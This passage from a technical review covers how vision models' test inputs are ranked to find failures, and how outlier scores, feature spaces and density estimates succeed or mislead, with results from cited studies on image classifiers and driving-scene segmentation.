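| ImageNet-100 | 86.9 → 87.4 | 86.1 → 86.6 | 84.4 → 85.1 |

The average gain was 2.0 points on ordinary images, 1.6 on corrupted ones and 9.3 on attacked ones. Because the gain was no larger on corrupted images than on ordinary ones, novelty does not seem to be what was missing under natural shift. The gains were smallest on ImageNet-100, which is the test closest to a current vision system because it uses full-size photographs and a vision transformer. Tuning on held-out training data gave atypicality a weight of only 1% there. Li and colleagues attribute this to the sparse feature space, which has many dimensions and few training images per class.

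Novelty accounts for only part of the gain, because DuFP also measures ambiguity from neighbours instead of from the softmax output. When Li and colleagues varied the weights on ambiguity and atypicality, mixtures usually did better than either alone, with ambiguity as the main signal and atypicality as a supplement.

The results on attacked images depend heavily on the attacks. Feng and colleagues reported an APFD above 98% for the Gini score on attacked digits, but here it was close to 50% on three of the four image datasets. Weiss and Tonella explain the earlier figure by noting that most attacks change an image just enough to flip its predicted label. This leaves the image near a decision boundary, with its probability split between classes, so it is easy to find with confidence scores. Attacks that push further probably produce confident errors instead. Neither outcome indicates much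 about the mistakes a model makes on unaltered photographs.

The comparison with surprise adequacy is less informative than it looks because Li and colleagues ordered inputs by surprise coverage, which deliberately mixes surprising and unsurprising inputs, instead of sorting them by surprise. This order scored close to 50% in most cases. For ordinary MNIST images, Weiss and Tonella report roughly 65% for coverage orders and 92.5% for sorting directly by distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA).

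### Images the model changed its mind about

Another way to find confident errors is to look at how the model behaved during training. Developers often save copies of a network's weights, called checkpoints, as it trains. The final model may assign a confidence of 0.99 to the wrong class for an image that earlier checkpoints labelled differently. NCIP, a method from *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses such disagreement to rank inputs.

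For each image, the program compares the probabilities from an earlier checkpoint with those from the final model, adds up the absolute differences and halves the sum. If the final model outputs (0.9, 0.1) and an earlier checkpoint output (0.3, 0.7), the result is 0.6. The program averages this result over 30 checkpoints. It also computes a confidence term, which is high when the final model's two largest probabilities are close. It standardizes the two terms so that they count equally, then adds them.

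The checkpoints come from the last 90% of training. Late in training, many classifiers pull each class into a tight cluster and spread the clusters evenly, a pattern called neural collapse. The program measures how even the angles between classes are at each checkpoint and picks checkpoints with different measurements, so the 30 copies are not all near-duplicates of the final model.

Liu and colleagues report the ratio measure, on which a perfect ranking scores 1. The averages below cover their ten image classifiers, two for each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

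| Order | Whole pool | First 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.560 | 0.171 |
| LSA | 0.836 | 0.613 |
| DSA | 0.914 | 0.677 |
| Maximum probability | 0.916 | 0.710 |
| NCIP | 0.929 | 0.739 |

Over the whole pool, DSA did as well as maximum probability, unlike in Weiss and Tonella's experiments. It did worse over the first 500 labels, which are the ones a team would pay for. Across the three studies, DSA tied with confidence scores in one, clearly lost in another, and nearly tied in the third. The density score LSA did worse than DSA in both studies that ran it.

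NCIP was better than the maximum probability by about 0.013 over the whole pool and 0.029 over the first 500 labels. These gains were modest but consistent. On the whole pool, NCIP beat every competing method for nine of the ten image classifiers. Its success suggests that the history of a model's own predictions contains signs of confident errors. It doesn't support using novelty to find them, since NCIP never compares an image with the training data.

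The only test under distribution shift used adversarial attacks. Over the whole attacked pool, NCIP averaged 0.937, DSA 0.898 and the maximum probability 0.895. The best method, TDPR, scored 0.946, but it needs labelled examples of failures to train a separate ranking model on how predictions develop during training. Over the first 500 labels, NCIP and the two simpler scores were all within 0.002 of each other. Even random selection reached 0.795, because the model failed on so many of the attacked images that labelling them in almost any order would reveal many failures. NCIP has not been tested in bad weather or an unfamiliar city.

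NCIP also requires the checkpoints, so it cannot be used on a model bought from another company. A team that trains its own models can store the checkpoints cheaply, and the extra computing time is small compared with the time spent labelling. Scoring a pool with the larger TinyImageNet classifiers took five to six minutes on the hardware used in the experiments.

### The same fault again and again

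All these measures count every wrong output as a separate fault, so a list can score well by showing the same problem repeatedly. In the ten-input example, the list with failures at positions 1, 2 and 7 has the same APFD as the list with failures at 2, 3 and 5. Suppose APFD instead counted causes, each at the position of the first input that reveals it. If the failures at 1 and 2 in the first list have the same cause and the one at 7 has another, that list would score 1 − 8/20 + 1/20 = 0.65. If the failures at 2 and 3 in the second list have different causes and the one at 5 repeats one of them, that list would score 0.80.

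Video makes repetition worse. At 24 frames per second, a strange five-second scene adds 120 nearly identical frames to the pool. Any score that depends only on the image will be almost the same for all of them, and if that score is high, the frames will use up 40% of a 300-label budget.

Liu and colleagues count kinds of failure by the pair of true and predicted class, so "dog taken for cat" is one kind and "cat taken for dog" is another. For one classifier, selecting 5% of the CIFAR-100 test images with NCIP revealed 374 kinds, compared with 360 for the Gini score, the best competing method. Using disagreement between checkpoints alone, without the confidence term and the careful choice of checkpoints, revealed only 260. Class pairs are a rough proxy for causes, since a dog can be mistaken for a cat because of its colour or a costume, and a dirty lens can cause errors in dozens of pairs.

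Some methods, such as DeepGD, select directly for variety. SETS first narrows the pool to uncertain inputs, then selects among them for both uncertainty and variety. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, SETS averaged 0.559 on the image classifiers over the first 500 labels, against 0.710 for ranking by maximum probability. Part of that gap may be an artefact of using SETS to rank a whole pool, when it is designed to choose a small set. But some loss is expected, because any method that skips a likely failure for resembling an earlier one scores lower on these measures.

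Selecting inputs for variety alone does little to find failures. Neuron coverage methods can order a pool by repeatedly picking the input that activates the most neurons that earlier picks did not. Weiss and Tonella found that most of these orderings did about as well as random ones. For a team that wants different kinds of failure, it makes more sense to rank by confidence and then thin out near-duplicates near the top of the list, as SETS does.

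Failures can also be irrelevant to the model's task. Berend (*Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing*, 2021) studied programs that generate test images by rotating, shifting and recolouring existing ones until a classifier fails. An outlier detector, set to flag any image more unusual than 99% of the training data, discarded 55% of the errors that one such program found on CIFAR-10. Retraining on the remaining errors made the model about 10% more accurate on a separate set of error cases than retraining on randomly chosen errors did.

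Berend discards inputs with extreme outlier scores, rather than inspecting them, because they probably have nothing to do with the task. This is reasonable for synthetic images, which can be distorted beyond anything a camera would record, but riskier for real ones. A detector that discards the most unusual 1% of road images may remove an image of an overturned truck along with the frames from a blocked lens.

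### Evidence from driving scenes

Street scenes viewed from a car are very different from small images of digits and clothing. The driving studies use segmentation models, which label every pixel, so an output is rarely entirely right or entirely wrong. Researchers usually measure quality with intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true regions of a class overlap, divided by the area covered by either or both.

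Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, used the Mahalanobis distance to decide which pixel predictions to trust. They used three networks trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes mostly from German cities, and recorded the output vectors of up to a million correctly classified pixels per class. From these vectors they computed a mean and a covariance matrix for each of the 19 classes. A new pixel's score is its distance from the distribution of its predicted class, and the system refuses to label pixels that score above a threshold.

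Lowering the threshold reduces coverage, the share of pixels that still get a label, but Henriksson and colleagues conclude that the method can greatly reduce the risk of misclassification among the remaining pixels. They define this risk as one minus the intersection over union. The result held on Cityscapes and on datasets the networks had not been trained on, recorded with other cameras in Germany, the United States and Israel. Their example of a safety requirement is a risk of at most 15% with at least half the pixels labelled. Before any pixels were rejected, the three networks had a risk of about 17% to 20% on Cityscapes, so meeting the requirement there takes only a small improvement.

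They also use the requirement to define "in-distribution". A dataset counts as in-distribution if some threshold satisfies both conditions on it, wherever its images came from, so the term depends on whether the model works on that dataset.

The result favours distance scores, but it is weak evidence for ranking by novelty. Henriksson and colleagues fit the distributions to the network's outputs, which are typically confident, so a pixel with an indecisive output gets a high score even if it shows ordinary tarmac. The score is therefore partly a confidence score. It also ranks pixels rather than images, so a team choosing images to label would have to combine a million or more pixel scores into one number per image. Averaging them could hide a missed pedestrian who takes up only a few hundred pixels.

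*Safety Monitoring of Neural Networks Using Unsupervised Feature Learning and Novelty Estimation* (Ranjbar, Hornauer and colleagues, 2022) scores the novelty of whole images using a second network, separate from the model it monitors. This network trains without labels on the same driving images, from the large BDD100K collection. It learns to recognize each training image as its own class, which leads it to give images that look alike similar embeddings. All embeddings have length 1 and so lie on a sphere, and the method fits a von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on a sphere, to those of the training images. The less likely a new image is under this distribution, the higher its novelty score.

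Ranjbar and colleagues then compared the novelty of images with how well SegNet, a segmentation network, segmented them, using the same training and test split for both the novelty scores and the network. They report that novelty could predict the network's performance profile. This is useful for a fleet that runs several models, since one set of scores can serve them all. But predicting a trend is easier than finding failures, because average quality can fall steadily as novelty rises while the model still segments many of the most novel images well.

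## How the choice of feature space changes what counts as an outlier

Every new photograph differs from every training photograph in some respect, so whether it is an outlier depends on which differences count, and the choice of embedding determines that. Ranjbar and colleagues measured novelty with a second network, while Henriksson and colleagues measured distances in the outputs of the networks they were testing. These two choices can produce very different rankings of the same images.

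*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* illustrates the effect of feature space with a collection of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. Suppose half the images show dogs and half show cats. If the representation records the breed, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, and every dog looks like an outlier. If it records only the species, dogs and cats are equally common. A team searching for other animals needs the coarser representation, which would be useless to a team searching for rare breeds. The paper concludes that the right representation depends on what the user means by unusual, and that this representation can be hard to specify even when the user knows what they mean.

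### What each representation keeps

Raw pixels keep all the information in an image, but the distance between two images' pixels is a poor measure of whether they show similar things. For example, a row of four pixels with the values 1, 0, 1, 0 is a tiny picture of stripes. Shifting it sideways by one pixel gives 0, 1, 0, 1, which is a Euclidean distance of 2 from the original, while a plain grey row with 0.5 in every pixel is only 1 away. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, note that images compared by pixels tend to group by colour, brightness and texture. They trained a generative model on CIFAR-10 pixels, and it assigned higher probability to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. The same kind of model was much better at detecting outliers when it used embeddings from a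 CIFAR-10 classifier.

The layers of the model under test discard more and more information as an image passes through them. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes how early layers detect edges and simple textures, which later layers combine into more complex features. By the second-to-last layer, a classifier has little use for information that doesn't help separate its classes.

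A self-supervised encoder learns from images without labels, and the information it keeps depends on its training task. MAE hides patches of an image and learns to reconstruct them. DINO learns to give similar outputs for different crops and altered copies of the same photograph, so it should keep what these versions share and lose some information about position, colour and sharpness. DINOv2 adds a hidden-patch task to DINO's method. Ding and colleagues applied the same nearest-neighbour score to all three encoders and to a vision transformer trained with labels, using ImageNet for the ordinary images. The table shows AUROC for detecting four OOD sets.

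| Encoder | OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | Textures | iNaturalist (species) | ImageNet-O (similar to ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| DINO | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| DINOv2 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Transformer trained with labels | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The nearest-neighbour score rated the species photographs as slightly less unusual than ImageNet's own images when it used MAE features, but it separated the two almost perfectly when it used DINOv2 features. Averaged over the four sets, results for the three self-supervised encoders ranged from 0.67 to 0.93. Replacing the nearest-neighbour score with either of two alternatives changed each encoder's average by less than 0.03. A team with time to compare either encoders or scores would therefore do better to compare encoders. The table can't show which training task is best, because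 DINOv2 learned from 142 million images and the other two self-supervised encoders learned from the much smaller ImageNet.

CLIP learns to match photographs with captions from the web, so its embeddings emphasise what captions mention. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) varied the category names and details in text prompts and found that CLIP responded strongly to the category but made little use of details such as "fluffy tails" or "blue eyes". Captions rarely mention a scratched lens or a traffic cone in the background, so training on them does little to make an encoder represent these things.

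### What a classifier never learned to tell apart

The model under test is the obvious source of embeddings, since it is already running and its features bear on its own decisions, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* largely argues against using those embeddings to detect new classes. In its simplest experiment, a ResNet-18 learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10 with 95% accuracy. When the network was then given images of dogs, their embeddings lay almost entirely on top of the cats' in a two-dimensional plot, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Fur and four legs are enough to tell a cat from a truck, so the network never had to learn what separates cats from dogs, and its embeddings barely record the difference.

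The network mislabels every dog, but the outlier score ranks most of them as ordinary because it relies on the network's own features. A team using this score to look for failures would therefore miss most of these errors.

The same paper estimates how much of the error comes from the features and how much from the score. It uses an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on the embeddings of both ordinary and OOD images and tested on new examples of each. Real scores are designed without access to the outliers, so the oracle's AUROC is used to estimate the best that any score could do with those features. If the oracle reaches 0.90, the paper treats the remaining 0.10 as irreducible. This slightly overstates the limit, because a linear classifier draws one flat boundary and would fail on a small cluster of outliers surrounded by ordinary images, which a curved boundary could separate. Still,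 for four networks trained on ImageNet, even the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder OOD sets from ordinary images. The hardest was ImageNet-OOD, which contains classes from a larger version of ImageNet that are absent from the usual 1,000.

Real scores did worse than the oracle, mainly because they also measure distance along directions unrelated to the difference between ordinary and OOD embeddings. To estimate this loss, the experimenters applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to both kinds of embeddings together. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average and, for the two vision transformers, closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

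Extra directions that don't distinguish outliers from ordinary images make outliers harder to detect, because they add random variation to the Mahalanobis distance. Suppose ordinary embeddings vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and outliers differ only by a shift of 5 in one direction. The shift adds 25 to the squared distance on average. With 32 directions, the squared distances of ordinary images have a standard deviation of 8, so 25 is a large difference and the AUROC is about 0.95. With 512 directions, the standard deviation is 32 and the AUROC falls to about 0.7, even though the shift is still present in the embedding.

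Discarding those directions requires knowing which ones they are. With one of the vision transformers, using the 32 directions that were best for detecting ImageNet-OOD made the Mahalanobis distance worse at detecting textures and species photographs. Two established methods, relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, are designed to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions using only the training data. On ImageNet-OOD, they barely helped the transformers and sometimes made detection worse.

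Turning to the logits does not avoid the problem, because the last layer computes them from the same embeddings. If dogs and cats overlap there, they overlap in the logits too. A small network trained on cars and trucks called dogs trucks with about the same confidence that it gave real trucks. Across 14 networks and three OOD sets, the maximum softmax probability missed an average of 66.5% of OOD images when the threshold accepted 95% of ordinary ones. (The "miss rates" below all use this threshold.)

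Confidence scores also produce false alarms, because an ordinary image can have an uncertain label. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects but carry one label, and the networks were much less certain about these photographs. With only such photographs as the ordinary set, the AUROC for detecting ImageNet-OOD was about 0.6. This result counts against using confidence to test where an image came from. The false alarms matter less to a team looking for wrong outputs, because a photograph with several plausible labels is a reasonable place to look for them.

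### The model's own features or someone else's

Photographs of dogs and cats at least come from the same kind of camera. One might expect a classifier's features to reveal an input as foreign as a handwritten digit among tissue slides, but they often don't. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, offer a theoretical reason. If every training image is an X-ray, being an X-ray does not help to distinguish one disease from another. They divide an image into class features $x_y$ and domain features $x_d$, such as the look of an X-ray, and assume the two are independent. If training compresses the image as far as possible while still predicting the class, they prove that

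$$I(x_d; z) = 0$$

where $z$ is the embedding and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In their example, a classifier could call Barney, a purple cartoon character, a dinosaur because it has learned to ignore the purple.

Yang and colleagues tested the idea on eleven datasets that each cover a single domain, such as satellite images, leaf diseases or playing cards. They held out a third of each dataset's classes as unseen classes, and took images of other domains from collections such as handwritten digits, house numbers and chest X-rays. The table gives the average miss rate, in percent, over ten of the datasets. The first row is for DINOv2 without fine-tuning, and the rest are for a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on the classes that were not held out.

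| Score and feature space | Unseen classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, DINOv2 | 79.7 | 0.9 |
| Nearest neighbours, classifier's features | 64.4 | 25.8 |
| Mahalanobis, classifier's features | 59.9 | 16.2 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 61.8 | 38.9 |

For satellite images, the softmax probability missed 49.8% of the images from other domains, which were not satellite images at all, but only 41.3% of the unseen types of land. The average Mahalanobis result also shows that the features kept a good deal of information about the domain, so the collapse is only partial. The theorem describes perfect compression, which real training may not reach, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not measure this information directly.

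DINOv2 has the opposite weakness. It almost never mistook another domain for the training domain, but it missed four fifths of the unseen classes within the training domain. An encoder trained on varied photographs can easily separate satellite images from other images, but it may place all satellite images close together. Ding and colleagues found an extreme case in microscope images, with healthy tissue as the ordinary data and tumours as the outliers. The nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.61 with DINO, and 0.85 and 0.88 with two encoders trained on tissue images. A tumour classifier depends on differences that hardly affect distances between DINO embeddings.

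A team can miss outliers with either choice of feature space. In the tested model's own features, a new object can look ordinary because the model doesn't represent what makes it different. An outside encoder may represent that difference but give little weight to something the model relies on. For example, Anthony and Kamnitsas's skin classifiers were sensitive to rulers in the photographs, but an encoder that concentrates on the main subject might produce almost the same features for the same skin with and without a ruler. For a road model, new objects usually appear in images from the same cameras and streets. This case corresponds to the first column of the table, where every method missed more than half.

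### A texture, a distant object and a faulty sensor

How much the dilemma matters depends on what is unusual about the image. The model's outputs are a poor guide to unfamiliar textures. The Textures dataset, which appears in Ding and colleagues' table, includes a "striped" class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that confidence scores from networks trained on ImageNet separated striped patterns from ordinary ImageNet photographs no better than guessing, because the networks often labelled the stripes with high confidence. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a detector based on the softmax probabilities of a colon-tissue classifier missed 96.1% of the texture photographs. Using distances in the classifier's own features reduced the miss rate to between 13% and 18%, and using distances in DINOv2's features reduced it to zero.

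In Ding and colleagues' results, DINOv2 was the best general encoder, but the older DINO did slightly better on textures. MAE did badly on everything else but came close to both on textures, probably because learning to reconstruct hidden patches rewards attention to surface patterns. In all these tests, the texture fills most of the frame. A strange patch of road surface is a harder case because most of the image is normal.

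Small, distant objects pose the same difficulty. Suppose an encoder divides a road image of 1,400 by 700 pixels into 5,000 patches of 14 by 14. An object of 28 by 28 pixels fills four of them. If the image's embedding were a plain average over the patches, the object would contribute 0.08% of it. Real encoders weight the patches unequally, but CLIP's weighting seems to make the problem worse. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) decomposed image embeddings into weighted lists of concepts and found that "dog" disappeared from the concepts with high weights when a dog moved from the centre of a picture to the edge. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) examined which parts of an image CLIP used to recognize a person next to a plane, motorcycle or bus. CLIP barely located the person, and its attention fell on seemingly random places.

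Crowded scenes add to the problem. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) found that the more objects a photograph contains, the farther its embedding lies from the label of any one of them. Beyond six to eight objects, the photograph was about as close to those labels as random noise was. This result concerns how well images match text, whereas an outlier score compares images with other images. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) trained linear classifiers to identify the attributes of individual objects from image embeddings alone. Accuracy fell from about 0.9 with two objects to about 0.6 with many, which was still well above chance. The embedding of a crowded street may therefore still contain some information about a strange object, but a distance computed over every direction can easily miss it.

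Scoring each patch separately, as the segmentation method with a library of ordinary embeddings did, avoids the averaging. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) takes 1,024 numbers for every patch from a late layer of DINOv2 and passes them to a small network trained to distinguish ordinary patches from OOD ones. The network processes one patch at a time, so ordinary surroundings cannot directly dilute a small object's score. The scores are not fully independent, though, because DINOv2 has already mixed some context from the rest of the image into each patch's numbers.

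Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about whole-image embeddings in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*. They fitted several models of ordinary data, including Gaussian mixtures and normalizing flows, to embeddings of Cityscapes images from four outside encoders. The unusual images included real road hazards and Cityscapes scenes with synthetic objects added. They report that the encoders detected unusual images better than existing methods. But the real hazard images come from separate recordings, so a high outlier score might reflect the different streets rather than the hazard. Editing an object into a scene can also leave traces that a real object would not.

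A sensor fault changes the whole image but not its content, so the layers and encoders that are best at recognizing content may be the worst at detecting the fault. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* points out that engineers design networks and alter their training images to keep predictions the same under such changes, so using those predictions to detect the changes works against the design. DINO's training on altered copies of images has a similar aim. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* found that the middle layers of a ResNet-18 detected altered images much better than its outputs did, and suggests the earliest layers as good candidates. However, the best layer varied with the kind of OOD image. Some layers separated OOD images from normal ones well but gave the OOD images the more ordinary scores, so a team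 without example OOD images would rank its list in reverse.

Detecting a fault is also a different task from finding the errors it causes. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) tested how well scores separate a DINOv2-based classifier's wrong predictions from its right ones on noisy, blurred or otherwise degraded ImageNet photographs. The maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.84 for noise, 0.85 for blur and 0.86 for weather effects. The energy score, which many papers prefer for OOD detection, had an AUROC of 0.78 for all three. Once a team knows a camera is faulty, the model's confidence still seems a reasonable guide to which frames it got wrong.

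### Larger encoders, more layers and two feature spaces

Encoders have improved, but not enough to resolve the dilemma by making every distinction anyone needs. On ImageNet-OOD, the miss rate of the softmax probability fell from 83.2% for a ResNet-18 to 56.2% for the largest DINOv2 model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that progress on similar-looking classes is slow. Even with the largest DINOv2, the oracle classifier fell more than 5 points short of perfect separation, and the best of six ordinary scores did worse than the oracle. Choosing directions with knowledge of the outliers closed much of the gap between that score and the oracle, which suggests that the largest model's features still included irrelevant directions.

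Some of the measured progress may also come from the encoder having seen the test classes. Among 54 networks, those whose pretraining included the larger ImageNet were much better at detecting images from ImageNet-OOD, which is drawn from that collection, but their accuracy on ordinary images was little different. This overlap makes the test a flawed measure of how a network handles unknown classes. Prior exposure might still help a team that inspects road images, because an encoder that has seen horse-drawn carts on the web is more likely to separate them from cars.

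Keser and colleagues' strongest evidence that their scores help find errors comes from removing the images they scored as most unusual from the input to segmentation networks. Segmentation quality on the remaining images improved as they removed more. An outside encoder can therefore pick out risky images without access to the segmentation model. As with the trend Ranjbar and colleagues found, the improvement does not show how many of the removed images were failures.

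Another approach is to combine several layers. Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, tested seven types of vision network and found that a single middle layer rarely beat the last one, but combinations of layers did better. For CLIP, they compare each layer's output with text descriptions of the known classes, take the highest resulting probability, and average it over a chosen set of layers. To choose the set without OOD examples, they score a batch of ordinary images with every combination and pick the one whose scores are most concentrated.

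With ImageNet as the ordinary data, this lowered the average miss rate over four OOD sets from 42.3% to 30.7% for one CLIP model and from 45.6% to 29.0% for another. On textures, the first model's miss rate fell from 57.3% to 25.5%, which fits the idea that earlier layers keep surface patterns. But on a set of scene photographs it rose from 37.4% to 45.6%. A rule based only on ordinary images has no information about where the outliers will differ, which is also why attempts to pick directions in advance failed. Supervised vision transformers gained very little from any combination, and the best layers to combine differed between ordinary datasets. The CLIP results are therefore a poor guide to how much a team would gain from using the layers of its own classifier.

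Yang and colleagues use two feature spaces in sequence. A filter first measures an image's distance to its 50th nearest training image in DINOv2's features and flags the image if that distance is larger than it is for 99% of training images. The remaining images are then scored using the tested classifier's features. Yang and colleagues don't average the two scores because each would make the combined score less accurate where it is weak. With nearest neighbours as the second score, adding the filter reduced the average miss rate on images from other domains from 25.8% to 2.5%. The rate barely changed on unseen classes from the same domain, from 64.4% to 64.3%, because the filter passes those images and the classifier's features are unchanged.

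Two drawbacks of the filter are that it flags about 1% of ordinary images by design and that it is sensitive to oddities in the training set. In a dataset of rocks, stray images such as a marble countertop pushed the threshold so far out that the filtered method missed 52.5% of images from other domains. Flagging 2% of ordinary images instead of 1% reduced the share missed to 27.9%.

Adding a feature score to a confidence score takes less compute than using a second encoder, but is less reliable. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tested the sum of the Mahalanobis distance and the softmax probability, after putting both on the same scale. The sum helped some networks detect textures but gave no clear advantage on species photographs or ImageNet-OOD. If the model's features do not contain the difference, neither score detects it.

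### Learning from known outliers

If the relevant directions depend on the outliers, a team could supply example outliers during training. Outlier exposure does this by training the classifier to spread its probability evenly over all classes on a collection of outlier images. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, this training made a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 better at detecting most sets of new classes, but not handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers used in training. The model also became less accurate on ordinary images, and its accuracy on familiar classes with a changed appearance fell by over 10%. Training a model to have low confidence on unfamiliar images also lowers its confidence on those it could have classified correctly.

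Giving outliers their own class has a similar limit. The experimenters trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It recognized bottles and cans as something else, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups.

A team that only wants to choose images for inspection can avoid the loss of accuracy by leaving the model unchanged and training a separate detector on fixed embeddings, as the patch method above does. The problem of coverage remains, because a detector trained on failures found in earlier rounds of inspection will be good at finding more of the same kind. If the first rounds turned up overturned trucks but no animals, the detector will have learned which directions in the embedding space distinguish those trucks, and images of deer may rank no higher than before.

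## How the density estimate can mislead

Even in a feature space that separates deer from cars, the score can rank a deer as ordinary because of how it estimates density. A finite set of training points does not determine the density between those points. Every score therefore relies on an assumption to estimate it, such as a bandwidth, a number of neighbours or a bell curve.

### Bandwidth, neighbours and bell curves

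Suppose a feature space has one dimension and the training set has 1,000 images. Of these, 980 show cars, and their embeddings follow a bell curve centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The other 20 show horse-drawn carts, and their embeddings lie around 8 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Carts are rare but legitimate traffic. The pool contains two new images, a typical cart at 8 and an odd-looking car at 3, and people must decide which to inspect first.

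| Score | Cart at 8 | Odd car at 3 | Ranked as more unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density, bandwidth 0.3 | 0.022 | 0.006 | car |
| Kernel density, bandwidth 3 | 0.008 | 0.080 | cart |
| Distance to 5th neighbour | 0.06 | 0.45 | car |
| Distance to 50th neighbour | 6.1 | 1.4 | cart |
| Mahalanobis, one Gaussian for all images | 5.2 | 1.9 | cart |
| Mahalanobis, carts as a separate class | 0 | 3.0 | car |

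(In the first two rows, a lower number means more unusual. In the others, a higher number does.)

With a bandwidth of 0.3, the bumps on the 20 training carts add up to a peak at 8. With a bandwidth of 3, they spread out so much that about two thirds of the density at the cart comes from the cars. As the bandwidth shrinks, the nearest bump outweighs all the others, and images end up ranked by their distance to the nearest training image. As the bandwidth grows, the ranking approaches a ranking by plain distance from the overall mean.

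The number of neighbours $k$ has a sharper effect. The cart looks ordinary up to $k=20$, then its distance jumps because the next neighbour is a car. Any group with fewer than $k$ training images looks unusual unless it lies close to a larger one, so choosing $k$ means deciding how many examples make something normal. At $k=50$, Berend's rule of discarding anything more unusual than 99% of the training data would remove half of the training carts. A team can also use the jump to find small groups, since images that look ordinary at $k=5$ and unusual at $k=50$ probably belong to them. Inspecting a few images from each group may be enough.

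The Gaussian scores depend on the class labels. If the labels put cars and carts in one "vehicle" class, the carts widen the fitted curve from a standard deviation of 1 to about 1.5, but the new cart is still more than five standard deviations from the mean. If carts have their own class, the same image, with the same embedding, is exactly at the mean of its class.

### Density in many dimensions

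In high dimensions, even an exactly correct density can mislead. In a standard Gaussian with $m$ dimensions, each squared coordinate averages 1, so the squared distance from the origin averages $m$. With 1,000 dimensions, samples lie near a radius of $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$, and the standard deviation of the radius is only about 0.7. The density is highest at the origin, $e^{500}$ times as high as at radius 31.6. Yet samples almost never fall near the origin, because the region around it has so little volume. Doubling the radius of a ball in 1,000 dimensions multiplies its volume by $2^{1000}$.

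A point at the origin is therefore unlike anything the distribution produces, but a density score ranks it as the most ordinary point. Neighbour distances have the same problem. With 10,000 training points from this Gaussian, the nearest one is typically about 41 units from a fresh sample but about 29 from the origin.

Kernel estimates also become hard to tune. Even with a bandwidth of 1, as wide as the data in every dimension, the training point nearest to a new sample gets more than $10^{60}$ times the weight of a point at a typical distance, so a few neighbours determine the estimate. These effects are weaker in real embeddings than the number of activations suggests, because real embeddings have correlated features and vary mostly along fewer directions.

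The typical set describes where samples do fall. For $N$ independent samples from a density $p$, it contains the sequences that satisfy

$$\left| -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(x_n) - H \right| \le \epsilon$$

where $H$, the entropy, is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the distribution and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. A typical input has about the average log density, so a density can be too high as well as too low. For a single point from the standard Gaussian, the condition reduces to $\tfrac12 \left| m - \lVert x \rVert^2 \right| \le \epsilon$. With 1,000 dimensions, a tolerance of 44 includes about 95% of samples, with radii from about 30.2 to 33.0. The left side is 500 at the origin, which is far outside.

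### High likelihood for the wrong images

Generative models learn a density from data, so they seemed to avoid the need to choose a bandwidth or assume a bell curve. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested them in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10 and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of pixel values. A lower figure means a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and SVHN's house numbers averaged 2.389, so the model assigned higher likelihood to the dataset it wasn't trained on. Ding and colleagues later found the same reversal. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the gap is about 3,300 bits.

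The same thing happened with a flow trained on Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures, which gave handwritten digits 1.833 and its own test images 2.958. Two other kinds of generative model, a PixelCNN (which predicts each pixel from earlier ones) and a variational autoencoder (which compresses and reconstructs images), also gave the wrong dataset higher likelihood. Averaging five flows did not help, and stopping training early would not have helped either. The effect does not hold in reverse, since a flow trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images lower likelihood.

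Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 flow, and fading images towards grey raised their likelihood. A team that used such a model to rank road images by how unusual they are would probably find frames from a covered lens below all the normal traffic.

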